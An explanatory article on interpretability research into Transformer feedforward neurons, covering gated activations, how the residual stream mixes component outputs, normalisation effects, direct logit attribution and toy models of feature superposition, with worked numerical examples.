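# Feedforward neurons in Transformers: why they are hard to interpret and how researchers read them

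## What is a feedforward neuron, and how much of a Transformer is made of them?

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Each of its layers contains a feedforward block (also called an FFN, or an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and the hidden units of that block are the feedforward neurons. A fairly small model has several hundred thousand of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, have long wanted to know what individual neurons do, because a model would be easier to check and correct if we knew what its parts did. They found that some neurons responded to one recognisable thing, but many others responded to several things that looked unrelated, and much of the field moved on to other units of analysis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since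 argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are more interpretable than most researchers had assumed.

### One layer, step by step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table called the embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, *d* is 4,096. Each position in the text has one such vector, and every layer changes it only by adding to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

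Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention block and then through its feedforward block. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to combine information from those positions, and adds the result at the current position. Only attention moves information between tokens. The feedforward block then passes the updated vector through a wider hidden layer and adds its result to the stream. It applies the same weights to each position separately. Its output at the word "bank" in a sentence about rivers therefore depends on what attention has already added to that position's vector.

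Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Both blocks actually receive a normalised copy of the vector, but Zhang and colleagues leave out the normalisation to make the additions easier to see. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

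The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour between attention, which mostly routes and combines information across positions, and feedforward blocks, which often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge.

### The block as a sum of neurons

The classic feedforward block is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}x + b).$$

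The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector from *d* numbers to a larger number of hidden values, one per neuron. The function *f* acts on each hidden value separately. In the original Transformer it was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the results back to *d* numbers.

Matrix notation hides the individual neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the same computation as a sum over them, which with the bias put back in reads

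$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}, \qquad a_i = f(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i).$$

The neuron "reads" the stream by taking the dot product of *x* with its read vector $w_{\text{in},i}$, which measures how far the stream points in that direction. Adding the bias and applying the nonlinearity gives a single number $a_i$, the neuron's activation. The neuron then "writes" by adding its write vector $w_{\text{out},i}$, scaled by $a_i$, to the stream. Training fixes both vectors, so only the activation changes from one token to the next.

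Suppose a toy block has width 2, three ReLU neurons and no biases, and the stream holds (2, 1). Neuron A has read vector (1, −1) and write vector (0, 3), so its activation is 2 − 1 = 1 and it adds (0, 3). Neuron B has read vector (−1, 0), so its dot product with the stream is −2. ReLU turns that into zero, so neuron B adds nothing, whatever its write vector. Neuron C has read vector (0, 1) and write vector (1, −1), so its activation is 1 and it adds (1, −1). The block's output is their sum, (1, 2), and adding it to the stream gives (3, 3).

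### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most recent models use a different neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, OLMo and Gemma among the models with gated activation functions, in which each neuron has two read vectors instead of one. In the common SwiGLU version the activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

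SiLU (also called Swish) behaves much like ReLU far from zero. For example, SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and SiLU(−5) is about −0.03. Between these points, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28. The second factor, $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, has no nonlinearity and can be positive or negative. The two factors can therefore combine in four ways, shown here with made-up values.

| Gate value | Up value | SiLU(gate) | Activation | Effect on the stream |
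|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds the write vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts it strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds it weakly |

A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector to the residual stream or add nothing, while a gated neuron can also subtract it. The texts that make a gated neuron's activation positive may have little to do with those that make it negative, so each sign may need its own description. Which sign counts as positive is a convention, because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both the up vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

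The weak cases in the table can still matter. One example is a neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the model over some 20 million tokens of text and sorted each neuron's activations by sign combination. This neuron's write vector closely matches the unembedding direction for the word "again", while both of its read vectors point roughly the opposite way. When the stream already points towards "again", both dot products are negative, so the activation is positive and the neuron adds a little more of the "again" direction. This happened in 17.34% of cases. The strongest examples were easy to interpret, because the current token was often "once" and "again" was a plausible next word.

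In 67.7% of cases the gate value was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron subtracted the "again" direction. The next word in these cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", a pattern with no obvious connection to "again". When the up value was positive, the strongest examples showed no clear pattern for either sign of the gate value. A tool that recorded only the largest activations overall would have missed the one readable case.

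### Counting the weights

In the classic design, the hidden layer is often four times as wide as the stream (*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2025). At that width, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ have 4*d*² weights each, or 8*d*² together. Attention has 4*d*² weights in four square matrices (for queries, keys, values and outputs), so the feedforward block has two thirds of the layer's weights.

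Gating adds a third matrix. The count for a SwiGLU block is three times the width times the number of neurons, a formula that *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) sets beside the same 4*d*² for attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of the 8B model: 32 layers, width 4,096, and 14,336 neurons per layer. That makes

$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 \times 32 \approx 5.64 \text{ billion}$$

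weights in the feedforward blocks. The whole model has 8.03 billion parameters, according to *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), so the blocks hold about 70% of it. Attention is smaller here than the classic formula predicts, because the 32 query heads in each layer share only 8 sets of keys and values. It comes to about 1.34 billion weights, and nearly all of the remaining billion or so sits in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to token scores.

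Multiplying the number of neurons per layer by the number of layers gives 458,752 neurons, the figure in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Each neuron has its own 12,288 weights, in two read vectors and one write vector. Spending one minute on each neuron would take a person more than 7,600 hours, which is one reason much recent work relies on automated descriptions.

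Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's single feedforward block with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. In the larger model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the feedforward blocks hold nearly all the parameters (114.71 of 116.83 billion). The router picks only 4 of 128 experts per layer, so most of the model's neurons are unused for any given token.

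### Why neurons looked like natural units

The nonlinearity is the reason to study neurons one at a time. The large number of weights would not be enough to justify it, because a hidden layer produces a vector, and a vector can be described along any set of axes, not only the neurons' own.

Ferrando and colleagues observe that in a network of two matrices with nothing between them, one can rotate the hidden vector by any amount, build the reverse rotation into the second matrix, and get the same output. The hidden coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything. This no longer works if a function acts on each coordinate separately between the matrices. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ,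 the axes on which ReLU acts are special. In a gated block, multiplying the gate and up values coordinate by coordinate has the same effect.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. The residual stream has no comparable operation that singles out its 4,096 coordinates, so researchers look there for meaningful directions and seldom for meaningful coordinates. A privileged basis makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with neurons during training, but the paper stresses that they often don't. It treats a privileged basis as only the minimum needed for "is this neuron interpretable?" to be a sensible question.

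### Terms for the parts and the tests

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the next word is probably a verb". The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively favor one, that a feature is any property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, very often a direction, whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model processes that concept.

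A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to one thing and *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. As Tigges and colleagues argue, the label depends on what counts as a single concept, and seemingly unrelated responses may turn out to have something in common once the computation they serve is clear. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than most writers. They call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to two concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both.

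Changing an activation to see what happens is called an intervention. The most common kind, *ablation*, removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in every pass through a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error (the loss) rose by 2.9%. Zero is not always neutral, though. If a neuron's activation is normally −1, setting it to zero amounts to pushing the residual stream in a direction it rarely takes.

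*Attribution* assigns a component a score for its share in a particular output. The additive structure gives a simple version for neurons. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token *t*, then, with the final normalisation held fixed, neuron *i* contributes

$$a_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_t)$$

directly to that token's logit. A neuron with activation 4 whose write vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction for "Paris" raises the logit of "Paris" by 2. The score covers only the straight path from the neuron to the output. A neuron in an early layer may affect the prediction entirely through the later components that read what it wrote, and its direct score would then be close to zero. Other attribution methods use gradients to take such indirect paths into account, at the price of approximation errors.

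Following those paths leads to *circuits*, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges.

Ablation experiments also need a measure of how much the model's predictions changed. Many use the *KL divergence*. If *P* is the distribution over next tokens before the ablation and *Q* the distribution after it, then

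$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "red" 0.2, and after an ablation gives each 0.5. The divergence, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. It reflects changes in confidence that a check of the top prediction alone would miss.

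### Three things "interpreting a neuron" can mean

Interpreting a neuron can mean describing what activates it, what it writes, or how it affects the model's predictions. To find what activates it, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages with the strongest activations and look for what they share. Gerstner and Schütze think this may be the most common approach. To find what the neuron writes, researchers compare its write vector with known directions, such as those of the unembedding matrix. This requires only the weights, not text. To find how it affects predictions, they use ablation or attribution on actual inputs.

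Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The write vector of the "again" neuron promotes "again" when the neuron's activation is positive, but the activation is usually negative, so the neuron usually suppresses the word. A neuron can also activate on a very consistent set of passages and have hardly any effect, if later parts of the model don't use its output. Barez and colleagues combine the requirements in their example of a straightforward case, a "blue" neuron that would be strongly active at the word "blue", close to zero elsewhere, and able to shift the model's output towards or away from blue when someone manipulates it. Tigges and colleagues put the neuron's role in the computation first and treat similarity among the activating texts as secondary. Researchers sometimes disagree over whether neurons are interpretable because they apply different standards.

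The architecture and training both make every version of the task harder. In the architecture, all components add their outputs to one shared stream, so anything that reads the stream later receives only the total. This is called additive mixing. Training may also lead a model to represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so that a single neuron may help represent several of them. This is called feature superposition, and it is still a hypothesis for large language models.

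## How does the residual stream mix what different parts of the model write?

Because the residual stream adds what each component writes, a researcher can split a neuron's input into one exact term per earlier component, but the size of a term does not reliably indicate how much that component mattered.

### Expanding a neuron's input

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any one token position, the stream after layer *l* is

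$$x_l = e + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(A_k + F_k\right),$$

where *e* is the token's embedding, $A_k$ is the output of the attention block in layer *k*, and $F_k$ is the output of the feedforward block. Each $A_k$ is a sum over attention heads and each $F_k$ is a sum over neurons. If we leave out normalisation for now, the input to neuron *i* before its nonlinearity is therefore

$$w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i \;=\; b_i + w_{\text{in},i}\cdot e + \sum_{\text{heads } h} w_{\text{in},i}\cdot r_h + \sum_{\text{neurons } j} a_j\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot w_{\text{out},j}).$$

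Here $r_h$ is what head *h* added, and the sums run over every head and neuron that wrote before neuron *i* read.

The last dot product, between one neuron's read vector and another's write vector, doesn't depend on the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call such products *virtual weights*, because they act like direct connections between components, even ones many layers apart. If neuron *j* writes (0, 3) and neuron *i* reads with (1, 2), the virtual weight is 6, so each unit of *j*'s activation adds 6 to *i*'s input.

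In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons in different layers form about 102 billion pairs. Each pair has two virtual weights because a gated neuron has two read vectors, so the model has about 25 times as many virtual weights as parameters. Training can't set each virtual weight independently, since they all come from the same 5.64 billion feedforward weights. For example, changing one neuron's write vector changes its virtual weights with every neuron in later layers.

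The expansion assumes that the model adds outputs to the stream unchanged, but some recent designs don't. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes two: Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs, and Hyper-Connections, which use several parallel streams. Each term in the expansion would need further coefficients in such models.

### Three writers and a threshold

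Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and three components write to it before a ReLU neuron reads it. Component A adds (1, 0), B adds (0.5, 0.5), and C adds (−1, 1). The neuron has read vector (1, 1) and bias −1.5. The dot products of the three additions with the read vector are 1, 1 and 0, so the activation is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Without A, the input would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and ReLU would turn it into zero. The same happens without B. Removing C changes nothing. A and B are both necessary, but different rules give different answers about how much of the 0.5 to credit to each.

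| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one writer and record the drop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Keep only one writer and record the activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the writers in every possible order and average the effect of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The averaging rule is the Shapley value from game theory, and here its shares add up to the actual activation. Other rules also have this property, and nothing in the network makes one of them correct. If A's term were 1.4 and B's 0.6, the neuron would still need both to activate. The Shapley value would still give each of them 0.25, but dividing in proportion to the terms would give A 0.35 and B 0.15.

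The neuron's activation also doesn't determine what was in the stream. It would be the same 0.5 for any stream whose two numbers add up to 2, such as (2, 0) written by a single component. A neuron with a different read vector could respond differently to some of these streams. With (1, 0), for instance, the dot product is 0.5 for the original stream and 2 for the single write. However, no later component that reads the stream could distinguish the three original writes from a single write of their sum, (0.5, 1.5). A researcher can distinguish them by recording every component's output during the run, which is why the expansion is useful.

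This mixing would happen even without feature superposition. Imagine a model with a separate dimension for every feature, including one for "this text is in French". Two attention heads might detect French in different ways and each add 1 to that dimension. A neuron that reads the dimension with a threshold of 1.5 would activate only if both heads contributed, so it would be just as hard to divide the credit between them. The problem comes from the addition and the threshold, so extra dimensions wouldn't solve it.

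### More write vectors than dimensions

Another difficulty is that the stream has too few dimensions, so a neuron's read vector may overlap with write vectors that have nothing to do with it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model of the classic design, there are 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and another 100 in later layers.

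Across all its layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 14,336 / 4,096 = 112 neuron write vectors per residual stream dimension, not counting attention heads. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B has 108, based on the dimensions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Deeper models tend to have higher ratios. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* give 280 for the 70B model and about 410 for the 405B model.

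At most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, so overlaps are unavoidable. We can estimate their size by assuming that all the vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. The squares of a unit vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*. The overlap with any fixed read vector therefore has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√*d*. For *d* = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

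One such overlap is negligible, but many neurons write at once. Independent overlaps are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so their sum grows with the square root of their number *n*:

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{n/d}.$$

For comparison, a write of length 1 that points exactly along the read vector contributes 1. If the neuron fires whenever its input exceeds 0.5, and the noise is roughly normally distributed, it will sometimes fire when the signal is absent.

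| Other active directions | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of firing without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 31% |

Even 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons would be about 4,600 directions, enough to make the noise as large as the signal. This estimate assumes random directions, equal strengths and independent activations. Trained models work much better than it predicts, so at least some of these assumptions must be wrong for them. Training can turn write vectors away from the read vectors they would disturb, and several neurons can write the same signal to make it stronger.

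Interference in real models can also be larger than the estimate. Activations are often correlated. For example, a French legal document tends to activate both the neurons for French and those for law. If 100 writes each overlapped with a read vector by +1/64, their contributions would add up to 1.56 instead of partly cancelling to about 0.16. A few very strong writes can also push interference above the estimate.

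Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the effects of crowding in a trained model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model had one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation, so they could compute its virtual weights exactly. They replaced the feedforward neurons with learned features, which are easier to interpret, and expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

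In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" straight to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason why this weight would be large if training could set virtual weights directly. It persists because other contributions usually outweigh it, so its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

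Removing the least effective 70% of the expanded model's virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error). But a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it mattered, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. The model is tiny, and larger ones may handle crowding better, but the result shows that a large virtual weight is not enough to establish a working connection between two components, even when both are easy to interpret.

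### Normalisation links every write to every reader

The normalisation left out so far rescales the stream before each block reads it. Most recent models use RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}.$$

The vector γ holds one learned multiplier, or gain, for each coordinate, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and usually adds a learned bias. One can account for the gains by multiplying them into the read vector before computing virtual weights, but the division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on the whole stream.

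In the earlier example the stream was (0.5, 1.5), with a root mean square of about 1.12. With normalisation and all gains set to 1, the neuron's input is 2/1.12 − 1.5, or about 0.29, so it still fires. Suppose a fourth writer then adds (3, −3). The dot product of this vector with the read vector (1, 1) is zero, so the expansion gives the fourth writer no influence on the neuron. But the stream is now (3.5, −1.5), with a root mean square of about 2.69. The neuron's input falls to 2/2.69 − 1.5, or about −0.76, and it stops firing. Llama's feedforward blocks have no biases, so this rescaling can't reverse the sign of a neuron's gate or up value in those blocks, but it can make both much smaller.

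Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component affects almost every later one through this shared scale. Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale, which means treating the divisor from an actual run as a constant. The terms then add up exactly to the neuron's input in that run, but they don't predict the effect of removing a component, because that would also change the divisor.

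Baroni and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the varying divisor. They fine-tuned every size of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model family, while replacing the divisor with a fixed constant in one normalisation step after another. For the largest model, the loss on text like the fine-tuning data rose by only about 0.03. However, the altered models made more confident predictions than the originals.

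Part of the explanation may be a small group of "confidence neurons" in the last feedforward block. These neurons have large write vectors, but they directly change all the output scores by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Their main effect is through the divisor: a large write makes the stream longer, so normalisation shrinks the contributions of other components and the scores move closer together. Fixing the activations of the top three confidence neurons at their averages raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with a constant divisor. A neuron can therefore affect the output in a way that no dot product with a reader or an output token would reveal.

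Some models also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, a design called Peri-Norm. In these models, how much a neuron writes also depends on the other neurons in its block.

### Later writes dilute, cancel and reinforce earlier ones

The divisor matters more in later layers because the stream grows. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that the stream's average length (its norm) increases from layer to layer in several language models. Addition alone causes some of this growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the sum of *L* independent unit vectors has an average squared length of *L*. After 64 such writes, the stream would have a length of about 8, and one more unit write would be an eighth as long as the stream.

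The stream's length grows faster when new writes point partly in its existing direction, a case that *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) emphasises. If all 64 writes were parallel, the length would be 64. In either case, an early write stays in the stream but makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks receive.

Later blocks can compensate by writing more strongly. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 models from nine families and found that the learned gains in front of the feedforward blocks grow with depth, which increases what those blocks read and can thereby increase what they write. The gains also change direction, turning through an arc of about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last in Llama 2 7B. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this pattern as a code for the layer's depth, but this is a hypothesis. Because the gains differ between layers, raw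 read vectors from different layers can't be compared correctly without them.

Later layers don't fully compensate for the stream's growth, at least in Llama 3.1 70B. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the stream on ten maths word problems. The relative size of the contributions fell sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages later layers from producing outputs large enough to match the stream's growth.

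Later components can also remove what earlier ones wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed that some neurons have write vectors pointing almost opposite to their read vectors, and suggested that these neurons clear space in the stream, perhaps only in certain contexts.

Suppose we return to the stream (0.5, 1.5) without normalisation and insert a ReLU neuron with read vector (1, 0), write vector (−1, 0) and no bias. Its activation is 0.5, so it adds (−0.5, 0) and leaves (0, 1.5). The original neuron's input is now 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so it no longer fires. In the expansion, writer A still has a term of 1, and the new neuron has a term of −0.5. If we remove A, the first coordinate becomes negative before the new neuron reads it, so that neuron stops writing too. The sum of all the terms then falls from 1.5 to 1, which is half the drop we would expect from A's term alone.

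Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure on a larger scale by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something, a positive value that it is strengthening something already there, and a value near zero that it is adding something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was briefly positive in the early layers, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and mostly positive in the second half. They acknowledge that the measure is crude. If a layer erases one feature and writes a new one, the measure would show only the erasure, and superposition makes the direction of a whole layer's output harder to interpret.

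### Some coordinates are unusually large

Because the stream has no privileged basis, a typical feature should spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√*d* of its length on each.

Tim Dettmers found, however, that some coordinates in trained models have values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 at some point in a test batch. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, a statistic that rises when extreme values are common. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions, but the measured value was far higher. It fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors, so the extreme values were tied to the coordinates.

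LayerNorm treats coordinates separately, which made it the obvious explanation for the outliers, but it doesn't seem to cause them. They remained when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with one shared gain for all coordinates. Rounding error doesn't seem to be the cause either. The researchers rotated a trained model's stream and all its matrices to match, which should change only the rounding, and the loss hardly moved. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and their streams had no preferred coordinates.

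That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered it the likely but unproven cause. A later experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports their view. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in a 12-million-parameter model removed the preferred coordinates. This is good evidence about the cause, though the model was very small.

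*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that in a set of modern models the outliers mostly help to predict common tokens. They also affect everything else in the stream. If 40 of 4,096 coordinates were 20 times as large as the rest, the root mean square would be about 2.2 times what it would be without them, and normalisation would shrink the ordinary coordinates by the same factor. A read vector with even a small weight on an outlier coordinate would receive a large input from it. Both effects violate the assumptions behind the noise estimate.

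Each layer only adds to what is already in the residual stream, so one would expect values along any axis to correlate from one layer to the next, whether or not the axis means anything. This probably explains much of the correlation that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report in *Transformer Dynamics*, though they call it unexpected in a stream without a privileged basis. They found that single coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B correlate strongly between adjacent layers, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

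### Splitting a prediction into direct contributions

The same expansion works for the model's output. With the final divisor *s* frozen, the earlier formula for one neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token *t* extends to any component *c* that wrote $r_c$ (where $u_t$ is again the token's unembedding vector):

$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot r_c}{s}\cdot u_t.$$

*Direct logit attribution* (DLA) scores each component of the model by its direct contribution to a token's logit. Ferrando and colleagues show that a component can be a whole block, one attention head or a single neuron. The scores, the embedding's contribution and any bias in the final layers add up to the logit.

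A component's score for a single token can mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Researchers therefore often compare the component's effect on two candidate tokens. If a head adds 2 to the logit for "Paris" and 1.5 to the logit for "Rome", it raises "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 0.5.

In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, Turner and colleagues split the prediction into the direct path from the input, the attention path and the feedforward path. The top token was "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feedforward path. The model predicted "E" because all three paths gave it a fairly high score and it had the highest total, so looking only at each path's top token would miss the model's answer.

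The scores add up exactly, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component from the final stream, because removing it would also change *s*. Baroni and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), and it was zero in the version with a constant divisor. The study covered heads in a small, old model, so the figure may not hold for neurons in current models, but the source of the error is the same.

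Even a perfect direct score omits the indirect paths, which are easy to see in a model with one layer. Leaving out normalisation and writing *U* for the unembedding matrix, the logits are

$$xU + \text{Attn}(x)\,U + \text{FFN}\big(x + \text{Attn}(x)\big)\,U.$$

The attention output appears twice, once on its own and once inside the feedforward block. Direct logit attribution credits attention only for the first appearance. Suppose a head directly adds 0.2 to the logit of "Paris" and also activates a neuron that adds 3. The head's score is 0.2 and the neuron's is 3, but removing the head would lower the logit by 3.2.

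Ablation would catch this effect, but Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which is known as self-repair. If another neuron responded to the head's absence by adding 2, the logit would fall by only 1.2.

Direct scores are probably more trustworthy late in the model. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the following layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had relatively little effect on the layers after it, although it affected the prediction about as much as skipping a layer in the first half. Most of a late layer's influence therefore seems to reach the output directly. Layers in the first half depended much more on one another, so direct scores miss more of what an early neuron does.

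## Why might one neuron carry several unrelated features?

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is feature superposition. Most features are absent from any particular text, so two features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) showed that small networks learn to represent features this way.

### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

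The simplest of their networks has *n* features and a hidden vector of only *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The features are artificial, so the researchers know exactly what the network ought to represent. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into the hidden vector *h* and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

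The column $w_i$ of *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*. The network recovers the feature by taking the dot product of *h* with $w_i$, adding a bias and applying ReLU. The dot product of $w_i$ with itself sets the strength of the feature's own signal, and its dot products with the other columns set the strength of the interference from other features.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers choose for each feature:

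$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from representing more than *m* features, so it keeps the *m* most important ones and discards the rest. Adding the ReLU lets it represent more, but only if the features are sparse enough, meaning that each is zero most of the time.

### A dimension of its own, a shared one or none

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a simple case, in which two features share a hidden vector of one number. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network can store them in opposite directions, *h* = $x_1 - x_2$, and read them back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This recovers both features exactly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as zero.

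If feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance *I*, and we ignore biases, the average losses are:

| What the network does | Average loss | With *p* = 0.1 and *I* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only feature 1 | *Ip* | 0.1 |
| Keeps only feature 2 | *p* | 0.1 |
| Stores both in opposite directions | (1 + *I*)*p*² | 0.02 |

At *p* = 0.1, sharing is best as long as *I* lies between 1/9 and 9. Below that range, the network does better representing only feature 1, and above it, only feature 2. At *p* = 0.01 the range widens to between 1/99 and 99, and at *p* = 0.5 sharing never beats the alternatives. Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size with different levels of sparsity and importance, and found the same three outcomes with abrupt boundaries between them.

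Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear readout of *h* can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. But the ReLU readout explains about 99% at *p* = 0.01. A researcher who tested this network with a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations) might wrongly conclude that it represented neither feature well.

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When the features were always active, the network represented only the top five. When they were active less often, it represented more of them, at first by putting pairs of features in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest.

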